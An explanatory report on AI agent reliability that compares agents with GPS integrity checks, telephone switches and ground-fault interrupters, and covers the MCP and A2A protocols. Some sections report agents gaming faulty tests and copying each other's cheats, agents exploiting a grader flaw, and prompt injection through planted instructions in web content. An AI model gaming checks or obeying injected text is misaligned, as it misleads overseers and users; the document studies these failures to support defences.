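Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent on every task would pass all five runs on 59 percent of the tasks and look perfectly consistent on them. Its average consistency score would be about 0.71 instead of 0.64. An agent with a perfect result on the 26 airline tasks could still fail up to 11 percent of the time on other tasks of the same kind.

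The researchers corrected this metric after releasing a draft. The original formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so a task with four successes scored the same as one with three. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's essay about the draft, reported scores between 30 and 75 percent. The tracker's corrected scores run from 55 to 87 percent, so most of the apparent improvement since the draft may come from the new formula.

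### How the 15 models failed

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier in the airline tasks because customer-service work is more structured, although they can't rule out that other differences between the two tests explain the gap.

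Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to take similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem.

The agents handled broken tools better than changes in wording. On the tracker's leaderboard, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for robustness to faults, but only two score that high for robustness to wording. An airline can't control how customers phrase their requests, though it can monitor its servers for faults.

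Calibration has improved noticeably. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80 percent confidence, it is right about 80 percent of the time. Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, has improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Discrimination scores on the leaderboard range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent completes 80 percent of its tasks but has one of the two lowest discrimination scores, 0.54.

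Discrimination may be more useful than calibration to someone deciding whether to check an agent's work. Suppose the household-supplies agent gets 25 orders in 1,000 wrong, twice the rate at which checking stops being worthwhile. If it marks 100 orders as doubtful and those include 20 of the mistakes, the user can check those 100 and ignore the rest, where only 1 order in 180 is wrong. If its confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, the unmarked orders are as risky as before and the user has to check all 1,000. Good calibration wouldn't help here, because an agent that reported 97.5 percent confidence on every order would be perfectly calibrated.

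Newer models break fewer rules. On the airline tasks, the rules covered unauthorized changes, correct amounts, identity checks and customers who try to get around company policy. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and serious violations were rare. The best compliance score on the leaderboard is 0.99, which means a violation in about 1 task in 100.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Their two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do. The researchers tested each set with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might have changed the results. The AI model that judged violations could make mistakes, and the choice of metrics was partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.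 These limitations are reasons to distrust small differences between models, but they do less to explain why reliability rose so much more slowly than accuracy in the same tests.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR measures how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It times skilled professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives each task to an agent six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. The horizon indicates how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works, and most agents finish such tasks several times faster than a person.

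*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the measure, found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. By March 2026 the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that figure literally, because the test has few very long tasks and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

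Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong. The repeated runs also show some of the inconsistency that the Princeton researchers found. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

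METR publishes no 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two published horizons gives a rough estimate. Its odds of success rise from 1 to 1 at the 50 percent horizon to 4 to 1 at the 80 percent horizon, where tasks are about 5.5 times shorter. At the same slope, odds of 99 to 1 would require tasks about 280 times shorter than at the 50 percent horizon, or roughly half a minute of human work. With the same slope, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a 99 percent horizon of about two and a half minutes.

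These extrapolations could be far off, because the real curve isn't that regular. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for the AI systems. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

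The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in these times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of what a particular agent can do today.

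### Will more capable agents be reliable enough?

Some people expect the gap between capability and reliability to close without special effort, because an agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* partly supports this view. It attributes the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. METR also finds very similar trends at 50 and 80 percent success, and expects the same at higher success rates.

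Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only for perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Below that point, two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. In their essay, the researchers concede that unpredictable failures might not matter if accuracy became high enough. For high-stakes work without supervision, they put that threshold at 99.9 to 99.999 percent, and they doubt that current kinds of agent are on track to reach it. They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so they reject a straight-line extension of the draft's trend, which would bring agents to full reliability in three years.

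METR's curve leads to much the same expectation. With GPT-5's slope, each doubling of the horizon cuts the odds of failure on a task of fixed length by a factor of about 1.8, so a tenfold cut takes about four doublings. Four doublings take 28 months at the original paper's pace, or 16 months if horizons double every four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent that now succeeds at a job 99 percent of the time would then need between four and seven years to reach 99.999 percent. This calculation assumes that the curve holds for very rare failures, which nobody has tested. If it does, agents will become more reliable as they become more capable, but much more slowly than the growth in horizons suggests.

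The Princeton metrics can also understate progress for some users. Rabanser and colleagues designed them so that better accuracy wouldn't automatically raise the scores, but better accuracy does help a user who is deciding whether to check an agent's work. If an agent's accuracy rises from 90 to 99 percent, it fails a tenth as often, and that alone may make checking unnecessary even if the remaining failures are just as unpredictable.

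The newest models on Princeton's tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four are noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The tracker has no results for the strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Evidence on these newer models comes mostly from real work, where tasks are less tidy than METR's, which are self-contained and can be marked by a computer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November and added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems and judged none of the results useful. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at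 real work?* that the research organization Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes agents that handle increasingly complex research tasks inside the company and succeed at them more often. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes a second OpenAI report, from November, on where the agents still fall short. According to that summary, they completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on the training of new models but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. A single average would hide these differences, and even on the training checks the agents failed about 1 time in 5.

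Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from OpenAI and Google with benchmark-based estimates of AI agents' time horizons, meaning the length of task they can complete at a given success rate. At 80 percent success, the estimate for the leading models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's horizon on its own research work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models on both measures reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. Some of the gap may exist, as Naam discusses, because real work includes tasks that nobody could complete. Even so, a company that relied on the benchmark estimate would probably give its agents much longer jobs than they can finish 80 percent of the time.

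## Catching, announcing and containing faults

An AI agent that fails at one in 20 or one in 100 tasks can still be safe to ignore if something catches the failure in time or keeps the loss small. GPS, the telephone network and household wiring all contain parts that fail, but users rarely notice because other parts detect and isolate the faults.

### Checking satellites against each other

Every GPS satellite broadcasts a health flag with its navigation data, and receivers ignore any satellite flagged as unhealthy. Ground controllers normally set the flag, and they may need hours to notice a fault. An aircraft can't wait that long, so its receiver also compares the satellites' signals with one another, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

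RAIM needs more than the four satellites that fix a position, because four distances produce an answer even if one of them is wrong. With a fifth satellite, the receiver can leave out each one in turn and calculate five positions. If all the signals are good, the five positions nearly coincide. A bad satellite distorts four of them, so they disagree and the receiver alerts the pilot. The receiver can't identify the bad satellite, because any four distances fit together perfectly. With six satellites it can, because the remaining five agree only when the bad one is left out. *Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitor (RAIM)*, a guide from the American business-aviation association NBAA, warns that a pilot without this check has no assurance that the GPS position is accurate.

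Aircraft have used RAIM since the mid-1990s. Blanch et al. (2012) report that it could keep the horizontal error within one nautical mile almost anywhere at almost any time, and within 0.3 nautical miles somewhat less dependably. That is accurate enough to cross a country but not to descend to a runway in fog. A planned successor will also use other countries' satellites. According to the *ARAIM Milestone 2 Report* by ARAIM TSG, a group of American and European agencies and universities, the successor must warn the pilot of a dangerously misleading position within six seconds on some approaches. Combining several systems gives a receiver 25 to 35 satellites to compare instead of five to ten. However, *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* points out that having more satellites also makes it more likely that one of them is faulty.

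### Two processors in step

The Bell System's large electronic switches had two copies of the central processor, which did the same work in step. Toy describes circuits that compared selected results inside the two copies every 5.5 millionths of a second. A mismatch showed that one copy was faulty but not which one, as with five satellites. A program then tested both copies, took the suspect one out of service and looked for the broken circuit board while the other kept handling calls.

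Sometimes the processor was too badly damaged to run that program. A timer then ran out, and special circuits connected a different combination of processor, memory and wiring. The new combination had to get through a maze of tests, with only one correct path, before the timer ran out again. If it didn't, the circuits tried the next combination. The switch therefore never had to rely on a faulty processor to detect its own faults.

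Bell's engineers tested these safeguards by deliberately introducing more than 50,000 known faults at a trial exchange in Morris, Illinois, and recording the test results for each. Repair staff could then look up a set of symptoms and find the circuit boards most likely to have caused them.

According to Kuhn, by the 1990s about half the software in a telephone switch was there to detect and correct errors. The network could also route calls around a failed switch, because switches exchanged data on their status and traffic throughout the day. Operators watched the network around the clock and could change routes manually. Although a switch could contain several million lines of code, software errors caused only 2 percent of the downtime Kuhn studied.

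Recovery was also a common point of failure. Toy attributes 35 percent of the early switches' downtime to faults that the switch failed to detect or isolate, and 20 percent to broken hardware. In Kuhn's data, 31 of 44 software outages happened while a switch was in recovery mode. These figures leave out the faults that recovery software handled without an outage, so they don't show that switches would have been better off without it.

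### Cutting off the current

When a fuse melts or a circuit breaker trips, one circuit goes dead and the rest of the building keeps its power. Both devices mainly protect wiring and equipment, as eLCOSH's *The Steel Toe*, a safety newsletter for construction workers, explains. They do little for someone getting a shock. A current of 10 milliamperes across the chest can reportedly be fatal, according to OCWR's *Protect You From Electrical Shock Hazards*, from the US Congress's workplace-safety office. A common 15-ampere breaker allows 1,500 times that current.

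The ground-fault interrupter fills this gap, because it responds when only a few milliamperes fail to return. It can cut the power within a fortieth of a second, according to the *Construction eTool* from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator. If a faulty appliance has no good earth connection, the interrupter trips only when a person touches the appliance. That person feels a shock but should not be harmed. The interrupter doesn't protect someone who holds both wires of a circuit, because the current through their body returns as normal.

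Electrocutions in the United States fell from an average of 1,101 a year in 1971–1980 to 249 a year in 2011–2023, according to *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters* by ESFI, an electrical-safety charity. Over that period the wiring code extended the requirement for interrupters from outdoor sockets to bathrooms, garages, kitchens and laundries. Other safety measures also improved, so the interrupters don't explain the whole decline. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission says in *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* (2008) that they contributed significantly. ESFI estimates there would be about seven times as many electrocutions without them. That would mean roughly 1,750 deaths a year, which seems too high, since the worst year on record before interrupters became common had 1,224.

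Total electrocutions are better evidence about safety than deaths from consumer products, which the charity reports fell more steeply, from 491 a year to 41. ESFI's yearly table shows consumer product deaths dropping from 180 to 60 between 2001 and 2002, while total electrocutions barely changed. A drop that sudden looks more like a change in how officials classified deaths than a change in safety.

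An interrupter can itself fail silently. Home inspectors tested 2,680 interrupters in 1,090 homes for the *GFCI Field Test Survey Report* (2001) by NEMA, the American electrical manufacturers' association, and found that 233, or about 9 percent, didn't work. Only 15 of these failed by not restoring the power. The other 218 still supplied electricity but gave no sign that the protection was gone.

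The commission's engineers responded in CPSC's *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* (2001) that an interrupter should supply power only when it can also protect. Critics worried that people would switch to an unprotected circuit if a failed device cut off their power. The engineers called this speculation and pointed out that devices were already failing unsafely. The change took 14 years. *NEMA And UL Revise GFCI Standard, Phase Out Old GFCIs* (Johnson, 2015) reports that since June 2015 manufacturers have had to make interrupters that test themselves and deny power if the test fails. A failed interrupter now leaves the householder with a dead socket, which is annoying but obvious, instead of a live one with no protection.

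### When every part has the same fault

Spare parts help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. On 15 January 1990, AT&T's network, which carried more than 70 percent of American long-distance calls, broke down for nine hours. *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper based largely on press accounts, reconstructs what happened.

The month before, technicians had installed the same software update on all 114 of AT&T's long-distance switches. That afternoon, a switch in New York detected that it was close to its load limit. It signaled the other switches to stop sending it calls, reset itself in four seconds and began sending out messages for the calls that had built up. A second switch received the first of these messages and started to record that the New York switch was working again. Another message arrived less than a hundredth of a second later, and an error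 in the update made the second switch overwrite data it needed.

The second switch detected the damage, handed its work to its backup processor and reset. The backup ran the same software, so when another two messages arrived close together, it shut down too. When the switch recovered, it sent its backlog in quick succession, which set off the same fault in other switches. About half of all calls failed, more than 50 million in total, until traffic dropped late in the evening and the network settled.

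Error detection, resets, backups and status messages all worked as designed, and together they spread the fault. The error appeared only when messages arrived very close together, so the update had passed extensive testing and run through the busy Christmas season. Kuhn still considers the basic design worth the risk, because switches have to exchange status messages to route calls around a failure, and over the years this prevented far more trouble than it caused.

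GPS had a common-cause failure in January 2016. The US Air Force blamed the ground software in a statement reproduced by Chronos Technology (2016), a timing company. The fault arose when controllers removed the oldest satellite from service, and fifteen satellites then broadcast a wrong correction for converting GPS time into civil time. Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, put the error at about 13 millionths of a second, more than 100 times the tolerance in the performance standard. Positions remained correct because receivers calculate them in GPS time, but some equipment that used GPS as a precise clock got the wrong time. The first satellite began sending the bad data more than eight hours before the Air Force confirmed that users had a problem.

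Each correction carries a reference date and is normally valid for six days, so receivers could reject the faulty one, dated May 2014, by simply checking the date. A majority vote among the satellites would have been more complicated and unreliable, since half of them had the error. Receivers that checked the date could use a correct correction instead, because every place on Earth always had at least one satellite in view that was still sending good data. Kovach and colleagues conclude that GPS never breached its performance standard for those receivers. The standard's limits therefore hold only for users whose equipment also checks the data it receives.

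### Jamming and spoofing

RAIM works well against accidental faults because a broken satellite's signal is unlikely to be consistent with the others. But a spoofer can counterfeit all the signals at once so that they consistently give the wrong position. Past failure rates are also a poor guide to attacks, because attackers choose when and where to attack.

Interference with aircraft GPS has grown quickly. The airline association IATA counted more than three times as many signal losses in 2024 as in 2021. Inside GNSS's *PNT Threats, Risks and Disaster*, a column on positioning, navigation and timing, describes local jamming and spoofing in America and Europe as "a fact of life" to which users are adapting.

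Airliners can adapt because they have other ways to navigate. Inertial systems track the aircraft's movements with gyroscopes and accelerometers and need no outside signal, although their errors build up over time. Crews can also use ground radio beacons, and controllers can follow most flights by radar. A crew that suspects spoofing can compare these sources and stop using GPS. Digital signatures are another defence. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo system has offered a service that lets suitable receivers verify that its navigation data is authentic, but the signatures don't stop an attacker from recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them with a delay.

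The Inside GNSS column argues that a long-term loss of satellite navigation is a greater risk than today's local interference. It cites a 2019 estimate, which it calls far too low, that losing GPS would cost the US economy $1 billion a day. It also reports that some companies say they could run a national ground-based backup for less than $90 million a year. At those figures, a backup that prevented the whole loss would pay for itself if it averted one 30-day outage every 330 years. The companies would profit from the contract, so their estimate may be too low, but the backup could be worth buying even at several times that price.

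### Warnings and limits for an agent

An AI agent's stated confidence is its nearest equivalent to a satellite's health flag. But ground controllers set the flag after measuring the satellite's signal from outside, whereas an agent's confidence comes from the same model that may have made the mistake. In tests at Princeton University, some of the most accurate models did little better than chance at telling their successes from their failures. The researchers note that an agent can't refer a likely failure to a person if it can't recognize one. They suggest also looking for outside signals, such as a sudden change in how often the agent uses its tools, but it is still an open question whether these predict failures.

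Permissions work like a circuit breaker. The software that connects the household-supplies agent to a payment card can refuse any order above $100 or from an unfamiliar shop. This works however badly the model has gone wrong, and engineers can test it like any other software. The limit has to be outside the model, because an instruction in the prompt never to spend more than $100 depends on the component that might fail. Like an interrupter, permissions also miss some faults. They would allow an order for a $35 filter that doesn't fit the fridge, because the order is within every limit.

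A confirmation step can catch the wrong filter if the user reads the order before approving it. The Princeton University researchers think coding assistants spread so widely despite their unreliability because programmers review the code before using it. But a user who has to approve every step can't ignore the agent. People who have approved 50 correct orders may also approve the next one without reading it, which lowers d, the share of failures that the check catches. Asking for approval only when an action is expensive or hard to reverse keeps requests few enough that people take each one seriously.

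Undo reduces L, the loss from a failure that nobody caught in time. The Princeton University researchers consider it especially important when no person reviews an agent's actions. Restoring a deleted file is easy if a backup exists, and most shops take returns. An email can't be unsent, but the software can hold it for ten minutes before sending it. Undo helps only if somebody notices the mistake while it is still reversible, so it works best with some form of warning.

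### Using one agent to check another

Many companies have one AI model review another's work. If both are copies of the same model, the arrangement resembles Bell's paired processors, which could catch a broken component but not an error in their shared software. Pan and colleagues cite experiments showing that copies of a model tend to fail together, so the reviewer may well approve the other's mistakes.

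A check that uses different information avoids much of this problem. Ordinary software could compare the filter's part number with the manufacturer's list for that fridge, just as the better GPS receivers checked a date. A check by another company's model may also help, although models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

A reviewer may catch a fault but fail to contain it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer, and Vaid counted any agent that used one to pass the test as cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the task was impossible.

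When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, marked as accepted or rejected. In these teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a line in the teams' instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 percent of agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

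In one experiment, a reviewer running on the same model as the workers rejected 171 of 172 cheats. A copy can evidently catch cheating well when the rule is explicit and the violation is visible in the code. But 59 of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat also cheated, even though the record nearly always marked it as rejected. The reviewer had labelled the bad code without removing it, so other agents could still copy a method that passed the test. Bell's software, by contrast, disconnected a suspect unit. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading.

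Restarting with a fresh agent reduced cheating. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Kuhn similarly found that a simple restart temporarily fixed many software faults in telephone switches.

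Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12 percent. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, but 82 percent did if the record already showed it as accepted.

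These percentages don't predict what happens in ordinary work. Every task had a test that only a cheat could pass, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80 percent of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

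A similar case arose at Google DeepMind without a planted cheat. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the company's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. Within an hour, they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick for exploiting it spread through the agents' shared library, and over the next 27 minutes the group "solved" the other 34. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes more generally from three other incidents that individually safe agents are often not safe as a group. A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore miss faults that spread between them.

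### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Agents also face a counterpart to spoofing, called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The model receives both the user's request and this material as text, and nothing in the text reliably separates instructions from information. An agent looking for a water filter could therefore follow an instruction planted in a product review. Nothing has broken, so a check for malfunctions won't detect the problem. A second copy of the model may not help either, because it could read the same review and follow the same instruction.

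Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, and they also filter what the models read. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither can guarantee that an attack will fail. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that the weakness might never be fully fixed. Attackers can also try repeatedly, so even a low success rate can leave a high risk. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 100 chance of working, 300 attempts have a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

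The more dependable defence is to limit what an agent can do after it has read something untrustworthy. An agent that browses the open web doesn't need access to the user's private email and the ability to send messages to strangers. A company can split the filter purchase between two agents. One reads the shop pages and passes on only a part number, a price and a delivery date, in a fixed format that ordinary software checks. The other has the payment card and never sees the pages. A planted instruction could still make the first agent report a false price or the wrong part, but it couldn't make the second send money to a new recipient or spend more than the card's limit.

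## Making products from different suppliers work together

When one agent passes another a part number, a price and a delivery date in a fixed format, that format is a small interface standard. Different companies could build the two agents and design the internals however they liked, as long as both agents followed the format.

### What the older standards specify

The US government publishes the specification for the civilian GPS signal, IS-GPS-200, for free. It gives the radio frequency, the pattern of 1,023 binary digits that identifies each satellite, and where each item appears in the data message, including the health flag. It also gives the equations for calculating a satellite's position from that data. Any company can build a receiver from this document without asking permission.

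Telephone companies had to agree on numbers and on signalling. ITU's numbering recommendation, E.164, limits an international number to 15 digits and puts a country code first, so any exchange can route a call. Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), another ITU standard, defines the messages that exchanges send each other over a separate data channel. One message carries the dialled number, and others report that someone has answered or hung up. Mobile phones also have to work with foreign operators' radio masts, and 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies, has written the specifications for that since 1998.

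For mains electricity, the most important quantities to standardize are voltage and frequency. European sockets supply 230 volts at 50 hertz, and American ones 120 volts at 60 hertz. Countries never agreed on a single plug. The International Electrotechnical Commission lists 15 types, and only South Africa and Brazil have adopted versions of the universal design it published in 1986. One standard per country was still enough to make sockets safe to ignore, because people use most appliances in the country where they bought them.

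When plugs don't fit, the incompatibility is obvious. A simple travel adapter hides it by letting an American hairdryer fit a European socket without changing the voltage, so the hairdryer burns out.

### How shared interfaces affect reliability

Without a common interface, connecting 20 agent products to 50 tools could take 1,000 separate connectors. A common interface reduces that to 70 implementations, one for each product and tool, and each has more users to find its bugs. Makers can also share a test suite instead of testing against every partner. A customer whose supplier fails can switch to another.

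Compatible systems can also back each other up. Eastern Japan runs on 50 hertz and western Japan on 60, so power has to go through converters to get from one to the other. When the 2011 earthquake and tsunami shut down power stations in the east, the converters could carry only about a gigawatt. The west couldn't send enough power, so the Tokyo region had to schedule blackouts.

But a shared interface also lets faults and attacks spread to more systems. The designers of SS7, the signalling standard that connects telephone networks, assumed that only trusted telephone companies would use it, so its messages carried no proof of who sent them. In 2017, thieves with access to the signalling network redirected the text messages that German banks sent customers to authorise transfers, and used the codes in them to empty the customers' accounts.

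A quirk in a shared interface can also cause problems for all its users at once. The original GPS message stores the week number in 10 bits, so the count returns to zero every 1,024 weeks. This had been in the specification for decades, but New York City's municipal wireless network still went down for more than a week when the count reset in April 2019.

The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents that can all contact each other form 45 pairs, and 100 agents form 4,950. A company can test each agent against the specification but can't realistically test every combination.

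### One tool call under the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. A program called a server offers the tools, and a client inside the agent's software connects to it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, sets out how the client and server communicate. Suppose a shop runs a server that the household-supplies agent can use to buy the water filter.

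The client first asks the server for a list of tools. For each one, the server returns a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema, a machine-readable definition of the inputs the tool accepts. The client passes this information to the model. The model chooses a tool and generates its inputs, such as a part number and a quantity. The client sends them to the server, which must validate them before running the tool. The server then returns the result.

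A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. A delivery date in the past produces a tool execution error that explains the problem. The client should pass this explanation to the model so that it can correct the date and try again. The server can also request more information, such as a confirmation from the user, which the client collects before sending the call again.

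Since July 2026, servers no longer keep track of a session between calls, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). When an agent creates a shopping basket, for example, the server returns an identifier for it, which the model has to include in every later call. Any of the shop's servers can then handle the next request, which helps at busy times, but the model may get the identifier wrong.

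The MCP specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, so two products can both comply with it even if only one asks before spending money.

### One hand-off under Agent2Agent

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers work that one agent delegates to another. For example, if the user wants a professional to fit the filter, the household agent could delegate the booking to a repair company's agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains the process.

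The household agent starts by fetching the other agent's card, a file normally kept at a fixed address on the company's website. The card lists the agent's skills, the ways to connect to it and how to log in. The household agent picks the first connection method it supports and sends a message asking for a visit on Saturday morning.

The repair agent can answer directly or open a task with its own identifier. It then reports the task's state, such as "submitted" or "working". If it needs the fridge's model number, it changes the state to "input required" and waits. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The agent returns the result, here a booking confirmation, as an "artifact".

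The household agent never sees the repair agent's model, tools or plan, so competing companies can cooperate without revealing how their products work. But this leaves the household agent with little to check. The repair agent itself reports the task as "completed", and would report the same if it had booked the wrong Saturday. Its card doesn't fully specify what it can do either, because, as Ghumare points out, the card describes skills with names, tags and examples that have no shared definitions. A model may have to guess whether "appliance servicing" includes changing a filter.

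### Who runs the protocols, and who uses them

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the Linux Foundation. The AAIF started in December 2025 with MCP among its first three projects. Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025) listed its platinum members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A2A joined on 17 August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the foundation had by then grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250.

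Each project keeps its own technical leadership. MCP's core maintainers help decide which proposals enter a release, and A2A's contributors debate changes in technical steering meetings. The foundation argues in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) that direct competitors will support a protocol together only if none of them controls it. Suppliers still have a larger role in these projects than in the older systems, where a government publishes the GPS specification and a United Nations agency publishes the telephone numbering plan.

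The current version of MCP, the fifth, dates from 28 July 2026. The maintainers plan to publish the next on 30 March 2027 and another every six months after that, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project blog. A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable specification, in March 2026. Its new message format broke software written for the previous version, and the official JavaScript toolkit took four months to catch up. MCP's TypeScript toolkit still uses the older protocol unless a developer switches on the new one, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

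Old and new versions will therefore coexist for some time. A GPS receiver from the 1990s, by contrast, can still calculate its position from today's civilian signal. Young protocols normally change quickly, but this gives engineers less time to build a record of how well any one version works.

Adoption has been fast. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer toolkits, four times as many as at the start of the year. By August, ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls had reached 98 times their January level. More than 150 organizations support A2A, and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to agents inside other companies' apps.

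None of these figures measures reliability. One developer's automated systems can download the same toolkit many times, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) acknowledges that usage figures can't show where calls fail. Both projects also have conformance tests, which are more informative. MCP's official Ruby toolkit passes all of MCP's tests. But these tests check whether software follows the protocol, so an agent can pass every one and still order the wrong filter.

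### Proving who sent an agent

A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know whom the agent represents and whether that person authorized the purchase. Developers traditionally register an application in advance with each service it will use. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that MCP instead connects clients and servers that may have no prior information about each other, which makes it easier for an attacker to trick a user into granting access.

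A2A deals with part of this problem by letting companies sign their agent cards digitally. The foundation calls the signatures "cryptographic identity verification", but in Ghumare's more careful account, a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it. The client still has to decide whether that key belongs to the real repair company and whether to trust the company with the job. An attacker could copy a trusted card and change only the address where clients send work. Checking the copy against the real company's key would expose the change, but a client that skips the check would send its work to the attacker.

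Telephone companies have a similar problem with caller ID, because scammers can falsify the number a phone displays. Since 2021, American regulators have required large carriers to attach digital signatures to calls. A signature helps trace a call, but a scammer can still call from a genuine number.

Agents also need a way to prove that they have the user's permission. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords, announced work on this in April. Existing login systems are designed for a person who is present, so users may have to give an agent their passwords. The shop then can't reliably tell who authorized an action or what limits they set. One FIDO group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is developing ways for agents to prove that they are acting for a user. Another, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications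 for payments.

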